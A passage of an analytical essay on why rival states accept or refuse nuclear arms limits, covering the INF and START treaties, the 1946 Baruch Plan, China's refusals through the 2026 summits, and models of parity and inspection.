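Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 2.2 missiles for every American one. Most of the imbalance was in shorter-range missiles, but the Soviet Union also gave up many more warheads on longer-range missiles, because each SS-20 carried three. The treaty also excluded British and French forces, as the United States had wanted from the start.

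The two sides gave up weapons of unequal value under the INF Treaty. American missiles in Europe could hit the Soviet Union, while the Soviet SS-20s mostly threatened America's allies. Gorbachev described the Pershing IIs as a gun held to his country's head. Soviet commanders supported the treaty as a whole because it removed the Pershing IIs, although many objected to losing the shorter-range missiles. The inspections were the strictest in any nuclear treaty to that point, and the Soviets had been willing to accept even more than Washington wanted.

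### Did the build-up force the concessions?

Advocates of negotiating from strength treat the INF Treaty as a near-perfect example. Moscow rejected the zero option in 1981, when the American missiles were only planned, and accepted it in 1987, when hundreds were in Europe. John D. Maurer writes that their deployment "compelled" the Soviet Union to sign. Edward Rowny, an American arms negotiator, recalls in *Edward L. Rowny*, a U.S. Army Corps of Engineers oral history, that six years of "firmness and patience" were starting to produce results by Reykjavik. Some people now use similar reasoning to argue that the United States should extend its lead in AI before it negotiates with China.

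Soviet records give this view some support. Shortly before Reykjavik, Gorbachev warned the Politburo that if it refused to compromise, "we will be drawn into an arms race that is beyond our strength." He said the Soviet Union would lose because it was already close to the limit of what it could do. This is the nearest Soviet equivalent to Kato Tomosaburo's admission in 1919 that Japan could not keep up.

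Holloway's *The Soviet Preparation for Reykjavik* reproduces a background paper that Soviet officials wrote for the summit. They judged their strategic offensive forces technically equal to America's, and their ground-based missile defences about level. But they thought the Soviet Union was four to five years behind in research on space-based defences, because it had worse optics, guidance instruments and small high-performance computers. The trend therefore favoured the United States. The officials were not panicking, because they expected no full-scale deployment in space until after 2010 and admitted that their information about American weapons might be exaggerated.

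In his 1987 book *Perestroika*, Gorbachev called it a delusion that the Soviet Union needed disarmament more than the West did. He had good reason to deny it, since admitting weakness would have invited higher demands. But by Morriss's figures, Soviet national income grew by only 2.4 per cent in 1984 and 3.1 per cent in 1985, the lowest rates since the war. Cheaper oil and a weaker dollar then cost the country about $7 billion in export earnings in 1986. American rearmament didn't cause the slowdown, which had begun in the 1970s, but it made keeping up more expensive.

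### What happened when the missiles arrived

Deploying the missiles immediately ended the negotiations. Amy Woolf, a nuclear weapons specialist writing for the Arms Control Association, concludes that deployment could hardly have been a sufficient incentive without a change of leadership. More broadly, she objects to starting from a successful treaty and working backwards to the spending that came before it. A trailing state can respond to a build-up in other ways, as Moscow did in 1984 by building more bases. Dobrynin, then still ambassador in Washington, thought Reagan's belligerence had "backfired" by making the Soviet leadership prepare for a long confrontation.

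The timing of START also fits the argument poorly. American defence spending rose by 34 per cent between 1981 and 1986, but the talks made no progress during that rise and only began to progress in 1986, after the increases had stalled. New American weapons may even have slowed the negotiations, because the two sides had to agree on limits and counting rules for each. The MX, a new American ICBM that carried up to twelve warheads, was supposed to be a bargaining chip. Woolf finds no evidence that the Reagan administration planned to trade it, and START I did not restrict it.

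In early 1987 Gorbachev made his most important concession, the separate INF deal. This is even harder to explain by pressure, because by then, according to Savranskaya and Blanton, he and his closest advisers had largely stopped fearing SDI. Soviet scientists such as Evgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev had told them it would not work, and two summits had made the United States seem less threatening.

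This evidence shows that the build-up was not enough on its own, but not that it was unnecessary. The Soviet Union had offered to reduce its SS-20s before the American missiles arrived, but never to give them all up. A treaty that abolished missiles on both sides required American missiles, or at least a believable plan to build them. A plan was enough for the shorter-range class, where Shultz got the Soviet Union to scrap 957 missiles by claiming a right to match them and agreeing to destroy 169 old American ones.

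The American missiles were in Europe under three Soviet leaders, but only Gorbachev gave up the SS-20 to have them removed. He thought that economic reform mattered more than the exact balance of forces, and that nobody would attack a country able to retaliate. The American build-up gave him something to bargain for, but he found the terms acceptable because of his priorities.

### START I and the meaning of stability

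Strategic arms mattered more to Gorbachev, who had hoped to sign a treaty halving them before Reagan left office in January 1989. The two sides did not sign START until July 1991. Cameron argues in his 2025 study that the Reagan and Bush administrations used the idea of strategic stability to tilt the nuclear balance in America's favour, continuing the competitive approach of the 1970s.

Until the spring of 1982, Reagan's officials did not talk about START in terms of stability, meaning forces that give neither side a reason to strike first. They began to do so when a popular movement to freeze nuclear weapons was threatening their new programmes in Congress. Secretary of State Alexander Haig wanted a proposal that would put the president "on the side of the Angels".

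The officials then defined the problem in a way that suited American forces. They called large multiple-warhead missiles in silos the most destabilising weapons, because they were fast and accurate and their owner might fire them early for fear of losing them. Most Soviet warheads were on these missiles. They described bombers and submarines, where the United States was stronger, as slower or less accurate weapons suited to retaliation. This description left out the stealth bombers and more accurate submarine missiles that the United States was developing. The Soviet version of stability would have limited SDI, cruise missiles and other new technology, where the United States led.

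Three terms in the treaty show whose version won:

- **Heavy missiles.** The Soviet Union had to cut its SS-18s, its largest ICBMs, from 308 to 154, with 1,540 warheads in all. The treaty also banned new types of heavy ICBM. Submarine missiles had no separate limit of this kind. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had told Reagan that the American proposals were meant "to affect their force structure".
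- **Bombers.** The treaty counted each of the first 150 American bombers with long-range nuclear cruise missiles as carrying ten, though a B-52 could carry 20. That allowed 3,000 missiles to count as 1,500. A bomber without such missiles counted as one warhead however many bombs it held. The Soviet Union got a similar discount, but its own analysts did not expect it to build enough cruise missiles to use it fully.
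- **Missile defence.** The Soviet Union had begun by refusing any cuts without new limits on space weapons. It dropped this condition in September 1989 and got no new limits. It could only declare that it might leave START if the United States left the ABM Treaty.

The Soviet Union did better on mobile ICBMs. American officials wanted to ban them because the United States could not target them, although they admitted privately that mobile missiles were harder to destroy and should therefore have been stabilising. The treaty allowed each side 1,100 warheads on mobile missiles, but required the missiles to stay in small areas most of the time, which made them easier to find.

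Cameron's evidence about American motives is strong, but a treaty designed only for stability might also have cut the SS-18, a powerful first-strike weapon whose silos were increasingly vulnerable to American missiles. Experts in the Soviet foreign ministry wanted to rely less on such missiles, so some of Washington's demands were in the Soviet interest too. The bomber rules are harder to defend on these grounds. Even Crowe said he was not sure he could explain why the Soviet side had agreed to count a bomber without cruise missiles as a single warhead.

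### Equal limits and unequal prospects

START I set equal limits on both sides, but its counting rules let the United States keep more warheads than the Soviet Union. The two governments disagreed about how many more.

| START I | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles and bombers allowed | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Warheads allowed under the counting rules | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Warheads each could really deploy, Soviet estimate | 8,336 | 7,380 |
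| Warheads each could really deploy, American estimate | up to 9,500 | about 7,000 |

The Soviet Union would have had 89 per cent as many warheads as the United States by the Soviet estimate, and about 74 per cent by the American one. By the figures used at Reykjavik in 1986, it had 11,000 strategic warheads and the United States had 13,000, a ratio of 85 per cent. The Soviet Union was therefore much closer to parity in warheads than when it signed SALT I. Supporters of the parity answer can fairly say that both START and INF set equal limits for forces that were already comparable overall.

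Writing about the INF Treaty, Morriss concedes that trends had turned against the Soviet Union but maintains that governments make deals based on the existing balance. Parity probably made it easier for Gorbachev to present the cuts at home as safe, but it doesn't explain why he kept conceding. The two forces had been roughly comparable since the 1970s, and for much of that time Soviet negotiators had refused the terms he accepted. Gorbachev was also much more willing than his predecessors to treat small differences as unimportant. He told the Politburo in May 1987 that if they began comparing rifle with rifle, they could forget about building socialism.

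Gorbachev knew the exchange was uneven. He complained to Secretary of State James Baker that American concessions were "just sunflower seeds" beside his own. He had hoped generous offers would lead Washington to make some in return, but Reagan and Bush faced less pressure to settle than he did. By 1991 he also needed Western money. Cameron links Gorbachev's haste to finish START that summer to a coming meeting of the G7 group of leading industrial democracies, where he hoped for a large aid package.

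The Soviet Union still benefited from signing. The INF Treaty removed the missiles its leaders feared most and improved relations with Western Europe, and destroying the SS-20s in Asia removed one of China's grievances. START I limited American strategic forces as the Soviet Union was becoming less able to match them. But the Soviet Union failed to restrain SDI or to get binding limits on cruise missiles at sea, which were among its main aims.

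The weapons the Soviet Union gave up were also worth less than they seemed. After the country broke up in December 1991, Russia could not afford to maintain its ageing arsenal even at the levels START I permitted. It would probably have lost many of those missiles anyway, and without a treaty the United States would have had no obligation to cut its own. A declining state can benefit from signing early, while its rival still takes its forces seriously. Gorbachev did not expect his country to collapse, though, so he cannot have signed for this reason.

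Washington pressed its advantage further in START II, signed in January 1993, which would have banned all land-based missiles with multiple warheads and eliminated the SS-18. Russian officials soon doubted that they could afford to rebuild their forces to fit these terms, and NATO's enlargement and its 1999 intervention in Kosovo added to their resentment. The treaty never took effect, and Russia abandoned it when the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002. Russia kept its SS-18s and later developed a new heavy missile to replace them.

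## Two refusals by the weaker side: the Soviet Union in 1946 and China since 2019

Successful treaties alone cannot show what makes rivals accept limits, because the same conditions may have existed when talks failed. In 1946 the Soviet Union, which had no atomic bomb but was rushing to build one, rejected an American plan to put all dangerous nuclear work under international control. Since 2019 China, while rapidly expanding its arsenal, has refused to negotiate limits with the United States and Russia, whose arsenals are several times larger.

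### The Baruch Plan

The Soviet Union agreed to discuss atomic weapons before it had parity with the United States. In December 1945, when only the United States had the bomb, the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers agreed in Moscow to propose a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. The commission began work in June 1946 with 12 members.

The American proposal was based on a report overseen by Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority. Their advisers, among them the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, doubted that inspectors could police national nuclear industries, since a plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs. They wanted an international authority to own the uranium mines and the dangerous plants, and to spread the plants among many countries. A government that wanted a bomb would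 then have to seize a plant openly, which would give other governments time to react.

President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan, which he did on 14 June. Baruch kept the proposed authority but added punishments for countries that broke the rules, and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto these punishments. The veto was the Soviet Union's main protection in an organisation where the United States could usually count on a majority.

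The order of the steps also favoured the United States. The authority would begin by surveying the world's uranium and thorium, so foreign experts would be searching Soviet territory early. It would take control of plants in stages, and the Americans would share technical knowledge in stages too. The Americans would stop making bombs and dispose of existing ones only when the controls were working and the punishments were in place, and Baruch gave no date for that. The United States had about nine bombs at the time. Truman wrote to Baruch in July that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure nobody else could arm.

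On 19 June Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate and later foreign minister, proposed the opposite order.

| | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Survey of raw materials, then international control of dangerous plants | Treaty banning the production, possession and use of atomic weapons |
| American bombs | Disposed of once controls work, with no date | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |
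| Checking | International authority with its own inspectors | National laws at first, with controls to be discussed separately |
| Punishing violators | No veto | Veto remains |

Both proposals would have ended with no country holding atomic bombs, but the two governments disagreed about which side would be vulnerable during the transition. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and laboratories to inspection while the Americans still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs with no means of checking whether Soviet scientists were building one.

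Even if everyone had kept to the Baruch Plan, American engineers, unlike Soviet ones, would have known from experience how to make a bomb. If the plan had later collapsed, the United States could have rearmed first. This breakout problem gave Moscow a reason to finish its own bomb before agreeing to give up nuclear weapons.

Baruch pressed for a vote before the end of the year, when several members' terms would expire. On 30 December the commission approved his plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote was not binding, because the Soviet Union could still use its veto in the Security Council, as it did when the commission's reports came up there in June 1948.

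Two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin had put Lavrenty Beria, his secret police chief, in charge of a crash programme to build an atomic bomb. In January 1946 he told Igor Kurchatov, its scientific director, to work on a grand scale and not to look for cheaper ways. Kurchatov's team started its first reactor on 25 December 1946, five days before the vote in New York. Soviet spies had already supplied the design of the American plutonium bomb, and the Soviet Union tested a copy on 29 August 1949.

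### Would a better offer have worked?

A trailing state that can catch up has little reason to accept terms that stop it from doing so. In 1946 Stalin could expect a bomb within a few years if he continued his weapons program, whereas if he signed, he could expect equality only at the end of a process that the United States might abandon at any stage.

American forecasts widened the gap. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years to build a bomb. American intelligence analysts were more accurate in October 1946, when they predicted a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. An official who accepted Groves's estimate had no reason to give up the American monopoly quickly, and so no reason to offer Stalin better terms.

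Some historians are more cynical and think neither government meant its offer seriously. Acheson and Lilienthal thought Baruch's demand about the veto would wreck the plan. The United States kept making bombs during the negotiations and tested two of them at Bikini Atoll in July. In August Truman signed a law that barred Americans from sharing nuclear secrets even with Britain. Gromyko, for the Soviet Union, asked the United States to disarm within months in return for a promise, while Beria's bomb programme went ahead at full speed.

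If this view is right, the Baruch Plan is weak evidence of how a trailing state responds to fair terms, because nobody offered any. A fairer offer was conceivable. In September 1945 Henry Stimson, the retiring secretary of war, had suggested that the United States approach Moscow directly and offer to stop making bombs and lock away those it had, if the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to similar restraint. Truman did not pursue the idea.

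Still, Stalin would probably have rejected even Stimson's terms. He gave the bomb programme top priority before he had seen any proposal, and the negotiations did not slow it. The Soviet wish to catch up therefore explains the refusal better than the faults of Baruch's plan do, although those faults made refusing easier. Getting the bomb did not make Moscow ready to accept limits either. The two countries first agreed to limit their nuclear forces 23 years later, when the Soviet arsenal was much larger.

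### "Special and primary responsibilities"

President Donald Trump began calling for nuclear talks with both Russia and China in 2019. His envoy, Marshall Billingslea, argued in May 2020 that steady investment in American weapons would help bring about a three-way agreement. If it did not, he said, the United States knew how to "spend the adversary into oblivion". Amy Woolf replied in her essay for the Arms Control Association that a large economy does not mean voters would pay for such a race, or that the armed forces would choose to spend the money on nuclear weapons.

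China did not join. Fu Cong, then head of arms control at its foreign ministry, said in July 2020 that Beijing would gladly take part the next day if the United States cut its arsenal to China's level, but that he knew this would not happen. Chinese officials have continued to say that the countries with the largest arsenals have "special and primary responsibilities" and must cut first.

China does have far fewer warheads than the United States or Russia. Pentagon estimates reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put China's total at more than 600 and the other two at more than 5,000 each. The US and Russian totals include retired warheads waiting to be dismantled, and without those each has around 4,000. Feng, in *Donald Trump's Nuclear Dream Plays Right Into China's Hands*, puts the Chinese figure at about 620 and cites a Pentagon forecast of more than 1,000 by the end of the decade.

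In 2020 the Pentagon put China's stockpile in the low 200s. It has therefore grown by about 70 warheads a year since then, and would have to grow by about 95 a year to pass 1,000 by the end of 2030. At 95 a year, China would reach 4,000 in the early 2060s.

American and Chinese officials met to discuss nuclear arms control in November 2023, the first such meeting in nearly five years. The meeting produced no results, and in July 2024 China suspended the talks, blaming American arms sales to Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims.

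### The end of New START

Until February 2026 the United States and Russia still limited their long-range forces under New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in 2010. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two sides used its single five-year extension in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, saying that Western support for Ukraine made inspections impossible (Breaking Defense, 2026). It promised to stay within the caps, and the Biden administration did the same.

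In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to observe the caps for one more year. Trump called this a "good idea", but *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Washington never formally answered. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without caps for the first time in more than half a century (Fortune, 2026).

Washington gave China as a main reason. Kimball (2026), in *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach*, quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio saying the day before that true arms control was impossible without China because of its "vast and rapidly growing" stockpile. Trump had said in January that he would make a deal with Russia alone, so insisting on China was a choice. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, also wanted a new treaty to cover Russia's short-range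 nuclear weapons. New START had left these out, and Russia has a large lead in them.

China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, replied to DiNanno on 6 February that China would not join disarmament negotiations "at this stage". He also urged the United States to accept Putin's offer. China stood to benefit, because a freeze would have kept the American and Russian arsenals from growing while its own grew.

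Russia said it would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned senators that if Washington began putting more warheads on its missiles, Russia could do the same and quickly pull ahead. American officials had to weigh the distant prospect of a larger Chinese force against a Russian force that could grow quickly.

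### The summits of 2026

Trump raised nuclear weapons with President Xi Jinping at each of their meetings in 2026. After the first, in Beijing on 14–15 May, he told reporters that he had presented a "denuclearization" proposal and received "a very positive response". He wanted all three countries to cap their warheads but gave no numbers. According to *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (Davenport, 2026), the Chinese foreign minister's statement on the visit did not mention nuclear arms control.

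Both governments did endorse a Chinese phrase, "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", which is as much about trade and politics as about weapons. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Trump and Xi Take a First Step Toward Better Relations* explains that China prefers to settle the overall relationship first, while the United States likes to start with specific issues. On that reading, the phrase may be groundwork for nuclear talks, though it may equally be a substitute for them.

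Xi visited Washington in late September. According to a White House document quoted in Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Трамп выступил за трехсторонние переговоры с РФ и КНР по вооружениям* (2026), Trump called for three-way arms control talks with Russia and China. China's list of results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), contains no limits on nuclear weapons. It includes a new dialogue on AI and a plan for the two militaries to sign a memorandum on crisis communication.

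Three weeks later the foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, repeated the refusal. Meng (2026), in *特朗普称美正就无核化问题与中俄磋商，中方回应*, quotes her as saying that China's nuclear forces were nowhere near the scale of America's or Russia's, and that asking China to join disarmament talks at this stage was unfair, unreasonable and impossible.

Xi, Putin and Trump then held their countries' first three-way summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November. The last of the four points in their declaration, published in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), commits them to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, but sets no limits, dates or agenda. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out that Xi left out the usual demand that the others make deep cuts before China would engage. This could be a real change, or simple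 politeness from the host. In Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026), published the next day, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, sees no grounds for saying that formal two-way or three-way talks will begin.

On the morning of the summit, Trump told Fox News that when he asked the Chinese to stop building, they replied "okay" but asked whether he would cut 2,000 American weapons. If the United States went from 4,000 to 2,000 and China stopped at 620, China would have 31 per cent of the American total, about half the ratio that Japan accepted in battleships in 1922. A Chinese government willing to sign that would not be insisting on parity. But no Chinese official has confirmed the exchange, and it is hard to reconcile with what Mao Ning said in October.

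Trump did not want to make that concession anyway. He told Reuters on the flight home that he loved the concept but that it was very hard for a country with 4,000 weapons to say "we'll give up half" (The Straits Times, *Trump says after talks with Xi and Putin a deal limiting nuclear*, 2026).

China has reasons to keep talking even if it never intends to accept limits. Feng argues that Beijing uses the promise of dialogue, and the threat to end it, to win concessions elsewhere. In May, Trump said he was holding back a package of arms for Taiwan worth up to $14 billion and called it "a very good negotiating chip". The package was still waiting for his approval in November. If the delay is one of these concessions, China has gained something from the prospect of nuclear talks without giving up any warheads.

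### Rising from behind

| | Soviet Union, 1946 | China, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | None, against about nine American bombs | About 620 warheads, against roughly 4,000 each for the United States and Russia |
| Expected trend | A first bomb within a few years | More than 1,000 warheads by 2030 |
| Talks | Joined at once | One meeting in 2023 and a new dialogue announced in November 2026 |
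| Condition for limits | The United States destroys its bombs first | The United States and Russia make deep cuts first |

In both cases the weaker side expected to do better by building weapons than by accepting limits, and asked the stronger side to move first. China's position also resembles that of the Soviet Union in 1964, when Moscow rejected President Johnson's proposed freeze. The Soviet Union then had 17 per cent as many warheads as the United States, and China now has about 16 per cent. Moscow agreed to talks four years later, when it was close to parity in land-based missiles.

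China has much further to go than the Soviet Union did. The Soviet Union matched the United States in missiles about six years after refusing the freeze, while China would need more than 30 years to match the American stockpile at the pace the Pentagon expects. If Chinese leaders are waiting for full equality, there will be no treaty for decades. They may have a lower target, such as a force large enough to be sure of retaliating, or one comparable to the 1,550 deployed warheads that New START allowed. China's total stockpile could reach that number by about 2036. Beijing has not said how much the others must cut their arsenals or how large it intends its own to become, so outsiders cannot tell how close its condition is to being met.

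Russia complicates matters by saying that France and Britain must join the talks if China does. An equal cap for the United States, Russia and China would also leave Washington facing two cooperating rivals, each with as many warheads as the United States.

### Secrecy and distrust

Both countries could have had reasons to refuse other than wanting to catch up. A weak country can use secrecy to protect itself, and inspectors would take that protection away. In 1946 American planners knew little about where Soviet industry was, and they would have learned a good deal from a survey of Soviet uranium, including how far the bomb programme still had to go. Gromyko proposed an international control commission in June 1947, but it would have made regular visits only to plants that governments had declared.

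China has a similar problem, since anyone who counts its missiles also learns where they are. Coe and Vaynman's argument that thorough inspections can expose a country to attack applies most strongly to small arsenals. But the need for secrecy explains less of China's refusal as its arsenal grows. In 2021 American researchers found some 300 new Chinese missile silos in commercial satellite photographs, and checking a cap on silos would require few visits.

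China may be less opposed to inspection than its public statements suggest. According to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026), a CNN source said in October that Chinese officials had been the first to suggest visits to each other's nuclear facilities. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) reports that Chinese officials denied this to the magazine *Arms Control Today*. The idea came up in quiet talks about an American accusation that China had carried out a small nuclear test in June 2020. Any visits would concern testing and would not limit the number of weapons.

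American missile defence gives China another reason to build. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) warns that Golden Dome, the defence system Trump announced in 2025, could fuel a new arms race. Missile defences most worry countries with small arsenals. If an American first strike destroyed three-quarters of China's warheads, about 155 would be left, fewer than the 200 interceptors that the ABM Treaty originally allowed each side. A similar strike on Russia would leave about 1,000. A cap on warheads that did not limit Golden Dome would therefore be a worse bargain for China than for Russia, much as an ABM treaty that did not limit American missiles would have been a poor bargain for Kosygin in 1967.

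China's leaders also suspect that Washington wants arms control in order to hold them back. They have some grounds for this, since DiNanno named "the breakout growth of Chinese nuclear weapons stockpiles" as one of his two priorities. Washington also hasn't shown that it has a workable offer. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) argues that Trump has talked about three-way talks since 2019 without producing a coherent plan. Like the Soviet Union in 1946, China may be turning down something the leading side has not thought through.

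David Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official, argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025) that China is building nuclear weapons to support a drive to replace the United States as the leading power, and that no American offer will persuade it to trade them for a stability that preserves American dominance. His theory and the catching-up argument both predict that a rising China will refuse limits, but they differ on what it will do later. If Trachtenberg is right, China will still refuse when it has 1,500 warheads or more, even if the United States offers equal numbers and limits on missile defence. But the Soviet Union signed SALT I even though it also wanted to displace the United States.

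## What the historical cases have in common and where they differ

In the table below, "ahead" means the side that led when the offer was made, and "gaining" means the side that looked likely to improve its position if the competition continued.

| Case | Ahead | Gaining | Asked first | Response | Terms | Lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Britain, in finished ships | United States, if Congress paid | Britain in 1919, United States in 1921 | All five powers accepted | Battleships at 5:5:3 | About 14 years |
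| Baruch Plan, 1946 | United States | Soviet Union | United States | Soviet Union refused | None | – |
| Missile freeze, 1964 | United States | Soviet Union | United States | Soviet Union refused | None | – |
| Start of SALT, 1968–69 | United States | Soviet Union | United States | Soviet Union accepted | Talks only | Ten years of talks |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | United States | United States, if Congress paid | United States | Both accepted | Equal, very low limits | 30 years |
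| Interim Agreement, 1972 | Soviet Union in launchers, United States in warheads | Each where it already led | United States | Both accepted | More launchers for the Soviet Union | Five years |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Soviet Union, in Europe | United States | United States and NATO | Soviet Union accepted after years of refusal | Zero for both | Until 2019 |
| START I, 1991 | About level, United States ahead in warheads | United States | Both, in 1982 | Both accepted | Equal limits, counting rules that favoured bombers | Until 2009 |
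| Three-way nuclear limits, since 2019 | United States and Russia | China | United States | China refused | None | – |

Fear of falling behind fits the most decisions to sign. Britain and Japan in 1922, the United States on launchers in 1972, and Gorbachev in 1987 and 1991 all expected to do worse without a treaty. Parity fits the start of SALT best, although the Soviet Union was still approaching it, and arguably fits START I as well. The wish to lock in a lead fits the American side of START I and the American refusal to limit MIRVs in 1972, but it never explains a whole treaty, because the side without the lead also had to agree.

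Both the parity answer and the fear-of-decline answer predict the refusals of 1946, 1964 and since 2019, because in each case the weaker side was still catching up, so it had neither parity nor a decline to fear. The two answers differ only when the weaker side is losing ground. Japan in 1922 is the clearest example, and it signed. The Soviet Union under Gorbachev is a less clear example, because its nuclear forces were still comparable to America's overall.

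Weaker states that are catching up do not always refuse limits, either. The United States trailed Britain in finished battleships in 1921 and had fewer medium-range missiles than the Soviet Union in 1987. It was gaining in both cases, and it signed both treaties because they gave it immediate equality. The offers that Stalin, Khrushchev and Xi turned down would have kept their countries behind for at least some years. The terms on offer may therefore explain these decisions as much as the balance of forces does.

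### Parity as a necessary condition

Morriss makes the fullest case for parity in his study of Russian and Soviet policy from 1899 to 1987. He compares six explanations: the military balance, the needs of the civilian economy, leaders' political interests at home, propaganda, fear of nuclear war (from 1945) and the threat from China (from 1959). He takes the leaders in order and asks which explanations fit each one's behavior.

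He concludes that parity was the necessary condition. Economic pressure was the most persistent motive for serious talks, but it did not decide policy. When Soviet leaders badly wanted to save money, they could cut their own forces, as they did in 1923 after their neighbours had turned down a mutual cut of 25 per cent. Fear of nuclear war persisted throughout the period after 1945, so it cannot explain why agreements came in some years and not in others. The INF Treaty counts against rivalry with China as the explanation. Soviet relations with Beijing began to improve in 1982, which should have made Moscow less willing to deal with Washington, but the treaty followed anyway.

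Soviet behaviour between 1955 and 1963 counts against the idea that a leading state wants a treaty to protect its lead. In 1955 and 1956 Soviet proposals moved towards Western positions. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and seemed to be ahead. Its interest in limited agreements faded, and it went back to demanding complete disarmament, which Morriss regards mainly as propaganda. By 1961 it was clear that the Americans had more missiles. In 1963, after the Cuban crisis, the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground.

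The weak point is how he decides that parity existed. He sets no threshold, such as 80 per cent of the rival's force, and he changes the measure from one treaty to the next. He argues that the test ban rested on parity in explosive power and SALT on parity in missiles and bombers. The percentages below come from the force table in his thesis, which he took from a popular book on nuclear war. The table's warhead figures are lower than Norris and Cochran's later counts.

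| Soviet forces as a percentage of American | 1964 | 1968 | 1972 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 25 | 81 | 142 |
| Submarine missiles | 6 | 6 | 69 |
| Bombers | 12 | 24 | 27 |
| All missiles and bombers | 16 | 44 | 94 |
| Warheads | 7 | 19 | 36 |
| Total explosive power | 13 | 45 | 98 |

The United States and the Soviet Union had rough parity in 1972 if we count missiles and bombers together, or explosive power, but not if we count warheads. None of these measures shows parity at the time of the 1963 test ban. A year later, the Soviet Union still had only 13 per cent of America's explosive power. Both countries could build hydrogen bombs by 1963, but that is a much looser kind of equality.

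Some earlier agreements also fit Morriss's rule poorly. In 1937 the Soviet Union signed a naval treaty with Britain, a far stronger sea power. The treaty restricted the kinds of warship each could build and required them to exchange information about construction. Morriss lists it as a success, but his rule holds only if the treaty was not "meaningful", and he gives no test for that word either.

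Even with a better measure, he would still be studying only one country. He acknowledges that he mostly leaves American policy aside, but a treaty needs two willing governments. In 1981 Edwin Meese, a senior adviser to Reagan, said that arms control deserved "benign neglect". The lack of an agreement in the next few years is therefore poor evidence about what Moscow required. The Soviet Union also moved from clear nuclear inferiority to rough parity only once, in the 1960s and early 1970s, so anything else that changed in those years could explain why it accepted arms limits.

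### What an inspector might see

Coe and Vaynman think the main obstacle to arms control is that inspections can expose a state's weaknesses as well as its cheating. States won't agree to a treaty if any inspections strict enough to detect cheating would also reveal too much about those weaknesses.

In their model, one state might arm and another watches it. If the watched state arms successfully, it becomes stronger and can demand more. The watching state can respond by arming too, imposing sanctions or going to war, all of which are costly. A treaty avoids those costs, and the watching state can use some of the savings to reward the other for not arming.

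With their discount for future payoffs left out, the treaty holds without inspectors if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

λ is the chance that one attempt to arm succeeds, τ is the chance that the watching state notices a failed attempt, S is the value the treaty saves, G is what the cheat would gain from success, and k is the cost of trying. The right-hand side is the average gain from cheating once. The left-hand side is the average loss from being found out and forfeiting the reward. A successful attempt is always found out, because a newly armed state wants its rival to know.

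Suppose 100 points are at stake. Without a treaty, the two states race, the watching state gets 70 points, the watched state gets 10, and 20 are wasted. If the watched state succeeded in arming in secret, it would get 70, a gain of 60. Each attempt uses up 1 of its points and succeeds one time in ten.

- Cheating once gains it 0.1 × 60 − 1 = 5 points on average.
- The treaty can reward it with up to 20 points, the amount the race would waste.
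- The treaty therefore holds if (0.1 + 0.9τ) × 20 is at least 5, which means that τ must be at least 17 per cent.

If attempts succeed twice as often, the watching state needs a 44 per cent chance of noticing a failed one. Weapons that a state can build quickly need much closer watching.

Spies and satellites may be enough to monitor compliance. If they are not, the watched state has to admit inspectors, who will also learn other things. If what they learn would raise the watching state's result in a race from 70 points to 90, that state would break any treaty that gave it less than 90. The watched state can expect about 15 points from expelling the inspectors and trying to arm (0.1 × 70 + 0.9 × 10 − 1). No treaty can satisfy both, because together they need 105 points and there are only 100 to divide.

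If inspectors learned nothing of military use except whether a state was complying, a treaty would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat. The two states could make inspections as strict as they needed, and inspectors cost very little compared with an arms race. An extension in Coe and Vaynman's appendix, where both states can arm and monitor each other, gives similar results.

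These conditions do not require the two sides to be equal. Relative strength affects how they divide the gains, and so the terms of a treaty, but unequal states can still agree. Parity is therefore secondary, though the balance of power still matters because a weak state usually has more to fear from inspectors than a strong one. Coe and Vaynman do not test parity directly.

### Iraq, the 1930s and the missile factory

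The most unequal pair in Coe and Vaynman's evidence is the United States and Iraq. Iraq had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It could have avoided the 2003 invasion by proving that it had stopped. But the office that hid the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to conceal a laboratory. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American officials mostly took his obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

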